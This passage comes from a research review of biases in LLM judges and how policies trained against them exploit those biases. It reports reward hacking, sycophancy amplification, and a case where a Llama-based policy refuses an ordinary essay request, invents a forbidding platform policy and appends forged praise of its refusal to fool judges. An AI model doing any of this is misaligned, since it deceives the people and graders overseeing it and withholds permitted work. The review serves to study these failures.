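In both cases the judge accepts 50 wrong answers instead of 31. The lenient judge also accepts more correct answers, so its accuracy barely changes.

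Cai and colleagues found that explanations made judges more lenient. On average, the criterion fell by 0.39 to 0.45, while discriminability rose by less than 0.1, a change indistinguishable from zero. Discriminability rose for about half the judges and fell for the others. Average accuracy fell by less than two points, so a developer who tracked only accuracy would have missed most of the change.

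The effect of leniency on accuracy depends on how many of the answers are wrong. At the average rates for plain justifications, explanations would raise accuracy from 73% to 82% if 10% of the answers were wrong, but lower it from 46% to 35% if 90% were wrong. Explanations would therefore reduce accuracy most on problems that the policy usually gets wrong.

### Explanations of wrong advice to people

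People also become more lenient when they read explanations, though perhaps less so than models. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) had 240 people decide whether used cars were overpriced, with advice from GPT-5.1 that was right 75% of the time. Half also saw explanations. Explanations made people follow correct advice more often, 74.6% of the time instead of 69.9%. People overrode wrong advice 37.7% of the time with explanations and 40.0% without them, a difference that could be chance.

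By the formulas above, the criterion fell by about 0.10 and discriminability rose by about 0.08. These people started from a similar position to the LLM judges, which rejected 42.4% of wrong answers that came without explanations. But the people's shift towards acceptance was only about a quarter as large. This comparison is rough because the tasks were different.

Giving people more AI assessments also made them more trusting. Participants who saw separate verdicts based on the car's photographs and its specifications overrode wrong advice 35.8% of the time, compared with 41.9% for those who saw only the overall verdict. The increase in trust came when the separate verdicts agreed, although the researchers had selected the cars so that agreement did not indicate accuracy.

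An older experiment in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (2023) found a larger effect. People who checked factual claims were right 49% of the time without help but 35% of the time when they read a wrong explanation from ChatGPT. This 14-point drop is close to the effect on LLM judges, but part of it may come from ChatGPT's verdict rather than its explanation, because the people without help saw no AI verdict, while the LLM judges always saw the answer.

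*Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* (2024) separates the effect of a deceptive verdict from the effect of its explanation. The researchers gave people deceptive verdicts on news headlines, some with explanations and some without. The verdicts alone produced about 70% of the total effect on belief, for both true and false headlines. If the same split applied to the fact-checking experiment, the explanations would account for about 4 of the 14 points.

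People who know the least about AI may be the most easily misled. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025), people without AI experience trusted wrong suggestions 73.3% of the time when given text explanations, compared with 36.9% for people with experience. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) found that explanations made people more likely to agree with a model whether it was right or wrong. When the model was wrong and gave an explanation without sources, people answered correctly only 17.2% of the time.

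In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), people discussed reasoning questions with an LLM adviser that argued for an assigned answer. These conversations were much more persuasive than a message that only stated the adviser's answer.

When people learned the correct answer after each conversation, an adviser that had always been right persuaded them 67% of the time, compared with 21% for one that had always been wrong. Without this feedback, the rates were 38% and 48%, so a record of bad advice did not make the adviser less persuasive. Flattery was the strategy most associated with persuasion, which is some evidence that people responded to more than the quality of the explanation.

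### Stronger and weaker advocates

When a question has no agreed answer, nobody can measure how often an argument misleads a judge. *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (Suttle and Lillis, 2026) studied 15 appeals on which the human judges had disagreed, five each from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland. Four advocate models wrote arguments of up to 300 words for both sides. Judge models then decided the cases after reading one argument for each side. There were 20 judge set-ups, some of which used the same model with more or less reasoning.

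The researchers assigned the advocates to sides at random. A judge that decided purely on the merits should therefore let each advocate win about half its contests with any other. If two advocates win $m_1$ and $m_2$ of their $n$ contests, the judge's persuadability for that pair is

$$p_2 = \frac{|m_1 - m_2|}{2n}.$$

If one advocate wins 75 of 100 contests, $p_2$ is 0.25, and if it wins all of them, $p_2$ is 0.5. Averaged over all pairs, persuadability ranged from 0.08 to 0.20, so the more successful advocate typically won 58 to 70% of the time. Some of this is noise, because the formula ignores which advocate won more often. With about 100 contests per pair, a judge indifferent to the advocates would still score about 0.04.

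The table shows seven of the 20 set-ups. The order test used only contests between GPT-5.1 and GPT-4o, usually the most unequal pair. In the final test, judges first decided a case without arguments, then decided it again after reading one argument against their verdict. Gemini 3.1 Pro replaced Gemini 3 Pro in both of these tests.

| Judge | Average persuadability | Highest for any pair | Verdicts reversed by swapping the order | Verdicts changed by one opposing argument |
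|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro, more reasoning | 0.110 | 0.172 | 11% | 7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, more reasoning | 0.103 | 0.233 | 18% | 11% |
| GPT-5.1, medium reasoning | 0.108 | 0.224 | 17% | 17% |
| DeepSeek-chat | 0.185 | 0.397 | 16% | 76% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, reasoning | 0.201 | 0.352 | 27% | 82% |
| Magistral Small | 0.109 | 0.216 | 38% | 86% |
| GPT-5 nano, minimal reasoning | 0.089 | 0.131 | 58% | 82% |

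A low score can mean that a judge has an independent view of the case or that it can't tell which argument is stronger. GPT-5 nano scored lowest, but swapping the arguments reversed 58% of its verdicts, slightly more than the 50% expected by chance. It also usually changed its verdict after a single opposing argument. Gemini's low score looks more like independent judgment, because its verdicts rarely changed in either test. DeepSeek-chat could evidently tell the advocates apart, but it ruled for one of them in about 90% of their contests, whichever side that advocate represented.

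Suttle and Lillis argue that a judge must be "persuadable, but not unduly so". The parties have a right to be heard, which means little if nothing they say can change the outcome. But if the better advocate nearly always wins, the outcome depends on who can find the better advocate. They do not name an ideal score, because competent judges disagreed about these cases and because how much advocacy should matter is a political question.

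### Legal content and rhetorical form

The stronger advocates may have won because they found better legal points or because they presented the same points better. To separate these explanations, Suttle and Lillis gave some advocates a summary of the arguments from the real case. If legal content made the difference, the summary should have helped weaker advocates catch up. With the summary, average persuadability fell in 14 of the 20 set-ups, but never by a statistically significant amount.

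In a more direct test, GPT-4o and GPT-5.1 each argued against themselves, and only one side had the summary. That side won more often in all eight combinations of advocate and judge, with win rates from 51% to 68%. Only one result was significant on its own, and the eight are not fully independent because the same two models wrote all the arguments. Still, they are reasonable evidence that legal content had a small effect.

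Persuadability was also lower for Irish cases than for American ones in 34 of 40 comparisons. The researchers expected this pattern if content mattered, because models know more American law and so can better recognise a good legal point. But with only five cases from each country, the difference may be due to the particular cases rather than the country.

The number of arguments also mattered, but the direction of the effect varied by judge. The advocate with more arguments won 55 to 59% of the time with the four Qwen judges, but 43 to 45% of the time with the two Gemini 3 Pro set-ups.

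The clearest evidence that form matters comes from Claude Sonnet 4.5. An opposing argument changed its verdict in 11% of trials when the prompt didn't include Claude's earlier answer, and in 55% when the argument came as a user's reply to that answer. The legal content was equally strong in both cases, so Claude was probably deferring to the user. GPT-5.1's rate fell slightly, from 17% to 11%.

Human experts only partly shared the LLM judges' preferences. Two law graduates compared 180 pairs of arguments, each pair for the same side of a case, and chose the argument in each pair that they thought was more likely to persuade a judge. Both preferred GPT-5.1's arguments overall, as the LLM judges did. But the LLM judges found GPT-4o's arguments the least persuasive, and neither graduate did.

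The LLM judges may have responded to features that the graduates considered unimportant. But the graduates agreed with each other on only 100 of the 180 pairs (Cohen's kappa of 0.116), so their ratings are weak evidence that the models' preferences were wrong.

### Why explanations can't be stripped out

An explanation works as evidence when it helps a judge tell right answers from wrong ones, and as rhetoric when it raises approval of both. The explanations in Cai and colleagues' experiment worked almost entirely as rhetoric on average, even when they contained no persuasive language. GPT-5.6 Luna was a partial exception. Plain justifications raised its discriminability by 0.50, but vague text also raised it by 0.29, so much of the gain may have been unrelated to what the justifications said.

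This supports only part of the content-over-cues view. A specific argument swayed judges when vague text did not, and adding rhetoric did not make it more persuasive. But judges accepted explanations that fit the answer even when the image contradicted them, so a plausible argument can also act as a cue. People's verdicts shifted in a similar way, though probably by less, which supports the shared-weaknesses view.

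A developer might delete an author label or a compliment, but deleting the persuasive language from an explanation would not solve the problem, because the plain version is just as misleading. The developer could delete the whole explanation when the answer is a name or a number, and judges in Cai and colleagues' tests were slightly more accurate without one. But a faulty step in the explanation can be the only visible sign that an answer is wrong.

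A judge of legal appeals, mathematical proofs or research proposals has to assess the argument itself. If the judge can't tell sound arguments from merely plausible ones, training on its verdicts will reward both, just as training on people's approval can teach a model to mislead them.

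## Whether stronger models, instructions or retraining remove the effects

A developer who can't delete a cue from an answer can instead try to make the judge less sensitive to it. The simplest approach is to use a stronger model.

### Stronger judges

Within the model families of 2024 and 2025, larger judges were often no harder to persuade than smaller ones. Hwang and colleagues tested 14 judges on 42 combinations of persuasion technique and benchmark, and counted the combinations in which each judge gave wrong maths solutions higher scores. Llama 3.1 70B did so in more combinations than Llama 3.1 8B, and GPT-4o did so in more than GPT-4o mini.

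This count leaves out the cases where persuasion backfired. Over all 42 combinations, GPT-4o's scores fell by an average of 0.7%, mostly because claims of majority support lowered them. Model size had mixed effects within the Qwen 2.5 family. The average score increase was 1.5% with 14 billion parameters and 1.1% with 72 billion, but the effect of the consistency appeal grew from 2.4% to 4.0%.

A larger model may have fewer biases, but each one may reduce its accuracy more. *BiasScope* (Lai, Ou and colleagues, 2026) automated the search for biases. A "teacher" model rewrites wrong answers to exploit a known bias, then uses the target judge's mistakes and its explanations of them to propose new biases. The program keeps a proposed bias if rewriting wrong answers to exploit it raises the judge's error rate on a second benchmark.

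| Judge | Biases found | Error rate before | Average error rate with a bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5, 1.5 billion parameters | 48 | 48.6% | 53.1% |
| Qwen 2.5, 7 billion | 27 | 43.4% | 48.1% |
| Qwen 2.5, 14 billion | 19 | 37.7% | 47.8% |

The smallest judge was already close to guessing, so it had little accuracy to lose. A bias counted if it raised the error rate at all, so some of the 48 biases found in this judge may also be noise.

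Lai and colleagues then used the method to build a harder benchmark, JudgeBench-Pro, on which four of five strong models did no better than chance. Its answers exploit biases that the search had found, so the error rate on it is closer to a worst case than to a typical rate.

Accuracy on ordinary answers poorly predicts robustness. In *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges*, two reward models built on Llama 3.1 8B each judged 83% of the original pairs correctly. Cues turned 11.4% of the first model's correct verdicts into wrong ones, and 23.3% of the second's. The researchers attribute the first model's greater robustness to more and better preference data.

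Judges from 2026 resist some cues better than older judges, but not all. Across the tests by Lukassen and colleagues, cues changed 14.0 verdicts in 100 beyond chance for GPT-3.5 Turbo, 8.7 for GPT-4o and 9.7 for the typical 2026 judge. The newer judges, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, had largely stopped reacting to answer order and famous names, but they reacted more strongly to emotional tone and to invented citations added to the better answer.

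Labels can still influence recent models. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) tested ten models, including Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and found that labels attributing answers to the judge itself or to another model biased verdicts in both directions. The researchers set reasoning effort to high wherever a model allowed it, but this did not remove the effect.

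### Telling the judge to ignore a cue

Hwang and colleagues also added a warning to the judge's prompt, telling it to ignore attempts at persuasion and grade only the quality of the solution. The warning reduced the effects of consistency and pity but not those of identity and reciprocity. This result is weak evidence against warnings in general, because it comes from only one judge (the smaller Qwen model) and one benchmark. Without the warning, no technique had raised that judge's scores there by more than 1.8%, so there was little effect for it to reduce.

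The 2026 results suggest that newer models may follow such instructions better. Lukassen and colleagues told every judge to ignore the order of the answers, their length and the assistants' names. Order and names swayed GPT-3.5 Turbo but hardly affected the typical 2026 judge. The prompt did not mention citations or tone, the two cues that most affected the newer judges.

Padding the better answer is a partial exception, since it still swayed the typical 2026 judge despite the instruction about length. An experimenter could test the explanation by adding citations and tone to the list, then removing the whole list.

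Courts rely on the same remedy. As Sklansky (2013) explains, an American judge gives an "instruction to disregard" when jurors have already encountered evidence that turns out to be inadmissible. Steblay, Hosch and colleagues (2006), in *The Impact on Juror Verdicts of Judicial Instruction to Disregard Inadmissible Evidence*, combined 48 studies with 8,474 participants. Inadmissible evidence reliably moved verdicts in the direction it supported, and the instruction did not effectively eliminate its influence. Appeals courts nevertheless repeatedly accept the instruction as a sufficient safeguard, according to *Can Jurors Disregard Inadmissible Evidence?*

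In a 2000 review, Joel Lieberman and Jamie Arndt concluded that most research finds jurors do not follow instructions to ignore evidence, and that these instructions may backfire by drawing attention to it.

Jurors are better at disregarding evidence when the instruction gives them a reason to doubt it. In a 1997 experiment, Saul Kassin and Samuel Sommers found that mock jurors disregarded evidence the judge had excluded as unreliable, but not evidence excluded on a legal technicality.

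Similarly, most LLM judges caught many more outdated citations in the test with the faulty register of internet standards once Shah and colleagues' prompt described the register as unverified or incomplete. That warning contained accurate information about the evidence, which an instruction to ignore persuasion lacks. In both cases the better instruction helps a judge decide how much weight the evidence deserves, which is a reason to explain why a cue is unreliable instead of only forbidding its use.

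A developer can also remove an author label from the prompt and run the judge again with no trace of the first reading, whereas a court can't make jurors forget testimony. Instructions therefore matter most for cues that are hard to separate from the answer, such as tone.

Courts have two further safeguards, cross-examination and deliberation. Cross-examination can expose a witness's error, and the witness's confidence then counts against them. An LLM judge that reads one answer once has no equivalent to cross-examination.

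Deliberation allows jurors to correct one another, but a panel of similar models may share the same mistake. An experimenter could measure the effect of discussion by borrowing the design of *Inadmissible evidence and juror verdicts* (Thompson, Fong and Rosenhan, 1981), which collected verdicts from 288 mock jurors individually and then from groups after deliberation.

### Asking the judge for its reasons

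Asking a judge to reason before scoring can increase its bias, even though it should make the judge examine the answer more closely. When Hwang and colleagues asked the smaller Qwen model to explain its evaluation step by step, the bias tended to grow because the persuasive language often became part of the justification.

*Faithful or Fabricated?* found the same problem when its prompt gave judges a list of criteria for comparing summaries. Redundant padding shifted verdicts by 4 to 11 percentage points with an ordinary prompt and by 9 to 14 with the criteria. Fluency was one of the criteria, which may have led the judges to reward the padding more.

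A stricter procedure worked much better. The judge first wrote notes on each criterion, quoting the passages that supported them, without giving a verdict. It then scored the summaries from those notes alone and could not revise the notes. With this procedure, padding and assertive wording each shifted verdicts by at most 2 points.

The procedure also made judges less likely to reverse their verdicts when labels changed. The researchers first showed the judges false labels for who had written each summary, then revealed the true ones. With the locked notes, judges reversed 5 to 22% of their verdicts after the correction, compared with 75 to 85% with the other two prompts.

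This stability may come partly from judges being more willing to declare a tie. When two unlabeled summaries had the same content, judges almost never declared a tie with the ordinary prompt but did so 82 to 94% of the time with the locked notes. Those ties were correct, but the same caution could make judges miss real differences between other answers. The researchers report no confidence intervals.

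Models with built-in reasoning seem more robust, but their general strength may explain this more than the reasoning does. In *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges*, cues overturned 10 to 12% of the correct verdicts of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o4-mini, compared with 35% for GPT-3.5 Turbo. The rate was similarly low, at 12.4%, for Kimi K2, which has no separate reasoning stage.

A judge that mentions a cue in its reasons may still be swayed by it. When Marioriyad and colleagues swapped the labels "1950" and "2025" on factual answers, 46% of Gemma 3 27B's reasons mentioned the date, as did 57% of Qwen3-235B's. The two models' choices still moved towards the newer label by 37 and 32 percentage points respectively, slightly more than those of GPT-4o, which never mentioned the date. On stories, Claude 3 Haiku's choices moved by 71 points, and it never mentioned the date either.

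A date can be relevant to a factual answer, so mentioning it is not always a sign of error. But a date matters much less to the quality of a story, which makes Claude 3 Haiku's failure to mention it more worrying.

A label may also affect a judge's explanation without changing its verdict. *Faithful or Fabricated?* compared explanations written with and without misleading labels, using only cases where the verdict stayed the same. By an automatic measure of wording, about 43% of Mistral-7B's explanations leaned towards the label's description, compared with at most 10% for three of the other models.

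People's stated reasons can be just as misleading, but with an LLM judge a developer can change the label and rerun the case to see whether the label affected the judgment.

### Retraining the judge

*Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* trained judges on examples in which a cue accompanied a wrong answer. The researchers started with questions that each had a better and a worse answer. For cues in the wording, GPT-4o wrote new answers that displayed the cue prominently and looked plausible but contained subtle errors. GPT-4o then checked that the original better answer was still better than the new one, and the researchers discarded the 11.9% of examples that failed.

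Judges that write out a verdict were first trained to imitate GPT-4o's reasoning on 100 examples of each cue, then trained further with reinforcement learning. The reward was 1 for choosing the better answer and 0 for choosing the worse one, minus 0.5 if the output had the wrong format.

Reward models output a score instead of a written verdict, so they needed a different objective. Let $s^+$ be the score of the better answer, $s^-$ the score of the original worse answer, and $\tilde{s}_i$ the scores of the $n$ worse answers with cues. Training minimises

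$$L = -\log \frac{e^{s^+/\tau}}{e^{s^+/\tau} + e^{s^-/\tau} + \sum_{i=1}^{n} e^{\tilde{s}_i/\tau}}.$$

The fraction approaches 1, and the loss approaches 0, only when the better answer scores well above all the others. The constant $\tau$ sets how much score differences count.

The table compares this training with ordinary training on the same kind of preference data. JudgeBench is a separate benchmark of answers whose correctness is known.

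| Judge and training | Correct verdicts overturned by cues | Accuracy without cues | Accuracy with cues | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, untrained | 26.9% | 71.8% | 61.4% | 37.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, ordinary | 20.7% | 73.1% | 64.9% | 53.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, with cues | 10.8% | 72.1% | 77.4% | 49.7% |
| Qwen reward model, ordinary | 33.3% | 77.0% | 56.9% | 60.9% |
| Qwen reward model, with cues | 12.2% | 75.5% | 80.5% | 58.3% |
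| Llama reward model, ordinary | 31.2% | 79.8% | 60.0% | 60.6% |
| Llama reward model, with cues | 9.3% | 77.2% | 83.7% | 56.6% |

Training with cues lowered accuracy slightly compared with ordinary training, by 1 to 3 points on the original pairs and by about 3 to 4 points on JudgeBench. Results on three other benchmarks were mixed, and the reward models improved on some. Most of the reduction in overturned verdicts came from the new examples, since adding them without changing the training objective reduced the Qwen reward model's overturned verdicts from 33.3% to 14.4%.

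However, the trained judges were more accurate with cues than without them, while a judge that had learned to ignore cues would do equally well in both cases. These judges may have learned that a cue marks the worse answer, because the training examples added wording cues to wrong answers. Most of the tests did the same, so treating cues this way would raise accuracy.

That habit would count against good answers with the same feature, just as the 2026 judges' bias against citations counted against better answers that had one. To find out whether retraining causes this problem, the researchers would have to test the retrained judges with citations, assertive wording and other stylistic cues on the better answer.

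Training and testing also covered the same list of cues, so the results provide little evidence about cues outside it. Automated discovery could extend the list. Lai and colleagues found that training a model on preference data built from the biases they had discovered reduced its bias further. Those biases included some less familiar ones, such as a preference for new or unusual information.

Human examiners can also practise on sample answers with known marks, but a model can train on thousands of examples, and a developer can then copy the trained model exactly.

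### Correcting verdicts afterwards

Another approach adjusts the judge's verdicts without changing the judge. *A CallM Judge Is a Better Judge* (2026) presents one such method, CaLLM, for judges that output the probability that people will prefer the first of two answers. CaLLM treats a bias as a mismatch between that probability and people's actual choices in a particular group of comparisons, such as those where the first answer is much longer.

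Suppose a judge gives the first answer a 70% chance in 100 such comparisons, but people preferred it in only 55. The judge is overconfident by 15 percentage points, so CaLLM would lower its estimate to about 55%. For a group $g$, the method defines bias as the largest such gap across bands of confidence $I$:

$$\text{bias}_g = \max_I \left|\,\mathbb{E}\left[Y - f(X) \mid X \in g,\ f(X) \in I\right]\right|.$$

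Here $f(X)$ is the judge's confidence, and $Y$ is 1 if people preferred the first answer and 0 otherwise.

A judge can appear well calibrated over all comparisons because its overconfidence about long answers and underconfidence about short ones cancel out. Lukassen and colleagues found that good overall calibration did not protect typed decision models against bias. CaLLM therefore uses multicalibration, which requires the judge's confidence to match people's choices within many groups at once.

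CaLLM converts each of the two answers into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its content and style, and takes the difference between the embeddings. A learning algorithm then uses these differences and the judge's confidence to look for patterns in the judge's errors, so the developer doesn't have to name the groups.

On five collections of comparisons, CaLLM reduced the median error by about 64% for answer order, 60% for length and 46% for favoring answers from the judge's own model family. The best alternatives reduced it by at most 36%, 22% and 31%, respectively. Specifying which answer was longer reduced CaLLM's remaining length error by about another third on average.

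Accuracy also rose by an average of 4.6 percentage points. A correction changes a verdict only if it moves the estimate across 50%. If the corrected estimate for the other answer is 60% and is well calibrated, switching to that answer makes the verdict right in 60 cases out of 100 instead of 40. Badly calibrated corrections, a particular risk with little data, can cancel this gain. On the smallest collection, with 709 comparisons, CaLLM only matched the accuracy of the best alternative.

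CaLLM needs many comparisons with known preferences, and its guarantees are weaker for rare groups and for biases that the embeddings do not capture. Its more basic limitation is that it corrects the judge towards human preferences, so it can remove a model's own weaknesses but not those the model shares with the people who supplied the labels. If those people reward length or unsupported citations, a perfectly corrected judge will predict that they do.

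Exam boards can similarly adjust the marks of an examiner known to be severe. But an examiner marks far fewer papers than a model can, so it is harder to detect a pattern as specific as harshness towards long answers on one topic.

### Reading and changing the judge's internal state

The last approach, which has no human counterpart, is to adjust a language model's hidden states, the long lists of numbers that each layer produces and the next layer uses. If a cue changes these numbers in a consistent way, researchers can detect the change and try to reverse it. Xu and colleagues did this with three open models, mainly Llama-3.1-8B.

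They first recorded the hidden states for an original answer and for the same answer with a cue. They kept only the pairs where the cue had moved the score by at least two points in the expected direction, and subtracted the original hidden state from the altered one. The typical difference across many pairs gave a direction associated with that cue. They also estimated the direction by finding the boundary that best separated unaltered answers from strongly affected ones. The two estimates were 50 to 57 degrees apart. Unrelated directions in a space this large would be close to 90 degrees apart, so the estimates overlapped but were far from identical.

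The next step was to test whether the direction affected scores or merely accompanied the effect. While the judge processed an answer, the researchers changed the hidden state $h$ at one layer:

$$h' = h + \alpha v,$$

where $v$ is the direction and $\alpha$ the strength of the change. Adding the direction for an unfavorable cue to an unaltered answer lowered its score as if the cue were present. Subtracting the direction when the cue was present brought the score back close to its original level. At least 93% of the judge's outputs remained valid, so the intervention had not simply broken the model.

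Any large enough disturbance might change a score, so Xu and colleagues repeated the experiment with random directions of the same size. These had less than about a tenth of the effect. The direction for a different cue had about half the effect of the correct one, but roughly three to four times that of a random one. The cues therefore seem to affect the judge in partly shared ways.

Xu and colleagues tested both adding and subtracting a direction on only three unfavorable cues. They caution that changing scores along a direction doesn't prove that the judge normally uses it. They present the intervention as a way to study bias, not as a remedy. Using it as a remedy would require knowing which cue was present, since subtracting the direction from an unaffected answer could distort the score.

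Prediction may be more useful. For each answer, the researchers measured how far the hidden state extended along the bias directions at every layer. They trained a simple classifier to predict from these measurements whether a cue would lower the score by at least one point, then tested it on three benchmarks not used in training.

They measured success by AUC, the chance that a detector ranks a randomly chosen unfair score as more suspicious than a randomly chosen fair one. Guessing gives 0.5. The classifier reached 0.82, while a language model given only the text reached 0.63. A more complex classifier did better on familiar benchmarks but reached 0.75 on the new ones.

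The comparison somewhat favors the internal method, because the text-based detector was not trained on examples of this judge's errors. The classifier was tested on new benchmarks but only on kinds of cue it had seen in training, so it might miss a new kind.

A detector with an AUC of 0.82 would also produce many false alarms. If its readings for fair and unfair scores follow bell curves of equal width, a threshold that catches 80% of unfair scores would also flag about a third of the fair ones. At an AUC of 0.63, it would flag nearly two-thirds. The better detector could help choose which verdicts a person should check first, but it could not safely overturn them by itself. It also requires the model's hidden states, which developers cannot access when they use a closed model through an ordinary interface.

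## Which weaknesses training against a judge exploits

Training against a judge can lead a policy to use a cue that raises its scores, without an experimenter adding the cue as in a perturbation test. If answers with a certain cue score slightly higher, the policy uses the cue slightly more often after each round of training, and over hundreds of rounds that use can become routine.

### How a small bias grows

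*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) analyzes this growth mathematically. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) usually trains a policy on a reward model's scores. The standard objective rewards high scores but penalizes the policy for moving away from its original behavior. Under the optimal policy, the probability of each answer $y$ is its original probability multiplied by $e^{\beta r(y)}$, then rescaled so that all the probabilities add up to one. The exponent contains the answer's reward, $r(y)$, and $\beta$, which sets how strongly training favors reward over staying close to the original policy.

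Suppose a cue adds a fixed bonus $\Delta$ to the reward and is otherwise unrelated to it. If a share $p$ of the original policy's answers contain the cue, the share after training, $p'$, satisfies

$$\frac{p'}{1-p'} = e^{\beta\Delta}\,\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

If a cue appears in 10% of answers and earns a bonus of 0.1 points, training with $\beta = 10$ raises its share to 23%, and $\beta = 50$ raises it to 94%. The judge's bias is the same in both cases, about as large as the strongest effect that Hwang and colleagues found for a single technique on wrong maths solutions. A cue that starts in only 0.1% of answers spreads more slowly, reaching 0.3% and 13% at the same two values of $\beta$.

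Shapira and colleagues applied their analysis to sycophancy, which they define as agreeing with a user's false belief. In their experiments, reward models often scored agreeing with the belief above correcting it, and which of the two scored higher predicted how the policy's behavior would change.

### More approval without more accuracy

A biased judge can still improve a policy if it rewards correct answers more than the cue and the policy can learn to produce them. In Wang's experiments with school maths, the policies mostly learned to win approval instead. The policies were small, with 0.5 or 1.5 billion parameters, and the judges had 0.6 to 8 billion. In the pairing described earlier, where the judge came to accept 91% of answers while accuracy fell, the policy was the smaller one and the judge had 3 billion parameters. Across all 12 pairings, average accuracy on new problems never rose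 by more than 4 percentage points, but acceptance rose in all 11 pairings where Wang recorded it. In the worst case, a judge with 1 billion parameters ended up accepting nearly every answer from a policy that was right 2% of the time.

Wang also ran a control that rewarded the policies for correct answers instead of the judge's approval. The larger policy's accuracy rose by 5.4 points, so its lack of progress when trained against the judge was due to the judge. The smaller policy gained 2.2 points, which could be chance, so it might have learned little in such a short training run whatever the reward. But its accuracy collapsed when it was trained against the weakest judges, which did not happen in the control.

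In 11 of the 12 pairings, the wrong answers that fooled the judge were shorter than those that did not, so the policies had not learned to pad their answers. An AI agent took 220 answers that the judge accepted but the answer key marked wrong, and sorted them by their first mistake. In 127 the mistake was a wrong plan, such as one that left out a step, in 54 it was an arithmetic slip, and in 28 it was a misread quantity. Most of the other 11 were correct or debatable. The wrong answers came with plausible explanations, which Cai and colleagues found mislead judges without any added rhetoric.

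*More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026) found the same pattern when a model trained on its own verdicts: its approval rate rose from 72% to 94%, while its accuracy stayed at about 20%. The new errors also fooled models that weren't involved in the training. When three judges from different model families all had to agree, they accepted 44% of the wrong answers before training and 65% after it. A panel of judges is therefore weaker protection against a model trained this way than a test on ordinary answers would suggest.

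Zhou kept accuracy low by making the model answer without reasoning. When the model could reason, it started at 84% accuracy, and approval exceeded accuracy by only about 9 points after training. A model that is usually right gives few wrong answers for the judge to approve, so the danger is greatest on tasks the model often fails.

Larger models can show the pattern too. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a policy similar to Gemini 2.5 Flash on hard maths problems, with the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite as the judge. Accuracy on new problems peaked at 73% and then fell, while the judge's rewards kept rising. A developer with an answer key could have stopped training at the peak, but one who saw only the rewards could not have detected the decline.

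In early trials of a debate version, the same researchers saw a policy exploit length. The policy acted as a critic and tried to convince the judge that each answer was wrong. Its critiques grew much longer, and it soon won on almost every question. Limiting critiques to 150 words solved the problem but left less room for useful detail.

### What policies learned from reasoning judges

Wang's judges answered yes or no without reasoning first. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested whether reasoning makes a judge harder to exploit. They used gpt-oss-120b, a large open model, as the gold-standard judge and had it score answers from 0 to 9. They trained smaller judges to reproduce its scores, some with a reasoning stage and some without. They then trained three policies of 4 to 8 billion parameters against these smaller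 judges and had gpt-oss-120b score the results.

On a fixed test, judges with and without reasoning agreed with the gold standard to a similar degree. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, the largest judge without reasoning scored 0.88 and a much smaller one with reasoning scored 0.86. But every policy trained against a judge without reasoning ended up exploiting it, receiving high scores from that judge while its gold-standard scores declined. Larger judges only delayed this. Policies trained against reasoning judges received high scores from both the judge and the gold standard, and their gold-standard scores rose fastest after about 700 to 1,000 training steps.

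The improvement was not real. The policy based on Llama 3.1 8B had learned to refuse requests. Asked for an essay of at least 350 words on habits for success, it replied that platform policy forbade such writing. It then marked the end of its response, added an assessment praising the refusal, and invented a policy that banned this kind of essay. The researchers found the same strategy throughout the more than 100 outputs they checked. Rewriting the gold-standard judge's prompt to warn against this strategy did not help.

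The strategy also worked on GPT-4.1, a judge that had no role in the experiment. On the creative writing part of the Arena-Hard benchmark, GPT-4.1 preferred this policy's answers to Gemini 2.0 Flash's about 90% of the time, which placed a small model above Gemini 2.5. The policies based on the other two models did not do as well.

The strategy is partly rhetoric, since it appeals to an invented authority and praises its own work. The rest is closer to forgery, because the marker makes the praise look as if someone other than the policy wrote it. In Hwang and colleagues' tests, claims that an expert had checked a solution hardly moved most judges. Testing a fixed sentence written by a researcher can therefore greatly understate what a policy can achieve after a thousand rounds of trial and error.

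The reasoning judges had learned from the gold standard's written reasoning, so the gold standard was not fully independent of them. When Liu and colleagues trained reasoning judges without that material, the policies exploited them as easily as they exploited the judges without reasoning. The policies may have fooled the gold standard partly because they were trained against judges that closely imitated it. GPT-4.1's verdicts are harder to explain this way.

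### Exposure

The policies in these experiments found different weaknesses, and a judge's error rates alone do not predict which one a policy will find first. A judge might accept a certain trick every time, but training cannot reinforce the trick until the policy happens to use it. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, combine the two conditions in a measure called exposure:

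$$\text{exposure} = \hat{p} \times \text{FPR}.$$

Here $\hat{p}$ is how often the policy produces a pattern before training, and FPR is the judge's false-positive rate for that pattern. Exposure multiplied by the number of answers in a training step is the expected number of undeserved rewards from the pattern in that step.

The researchers tested the exposure measure in 36 training runs, using a 1.5-billion-parameter policy and seven judges that checked each maths answer against a reference. The patterns were 14 kinds of answer that made no attempt at a solution. The policy learned to exploit at least one of them in 12 runs. The first pattern it exploited had the highest exposure in all 12 runs, the highest false-positive rate in 6, and the highest starting frequency in 2.

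A hypothetical example shows why the two rankings can differ. A policy gives 1,000 answers, all wrong, to questions that are too hard for it, and the judge accepts 20% of them. One cue is common and has a small effect, and another is rare and has a large one.

| | Common cue | Rare cue |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptance without the cue | 18% | 18% |
| Acceptance with the cue | 23% | 90% |
| Answers containing the cue | 400 | 2 |
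| Accepted answers containing the cue | 92 | 1.8 |
| Acceptances above the 20% average | 12 | 1.4 |

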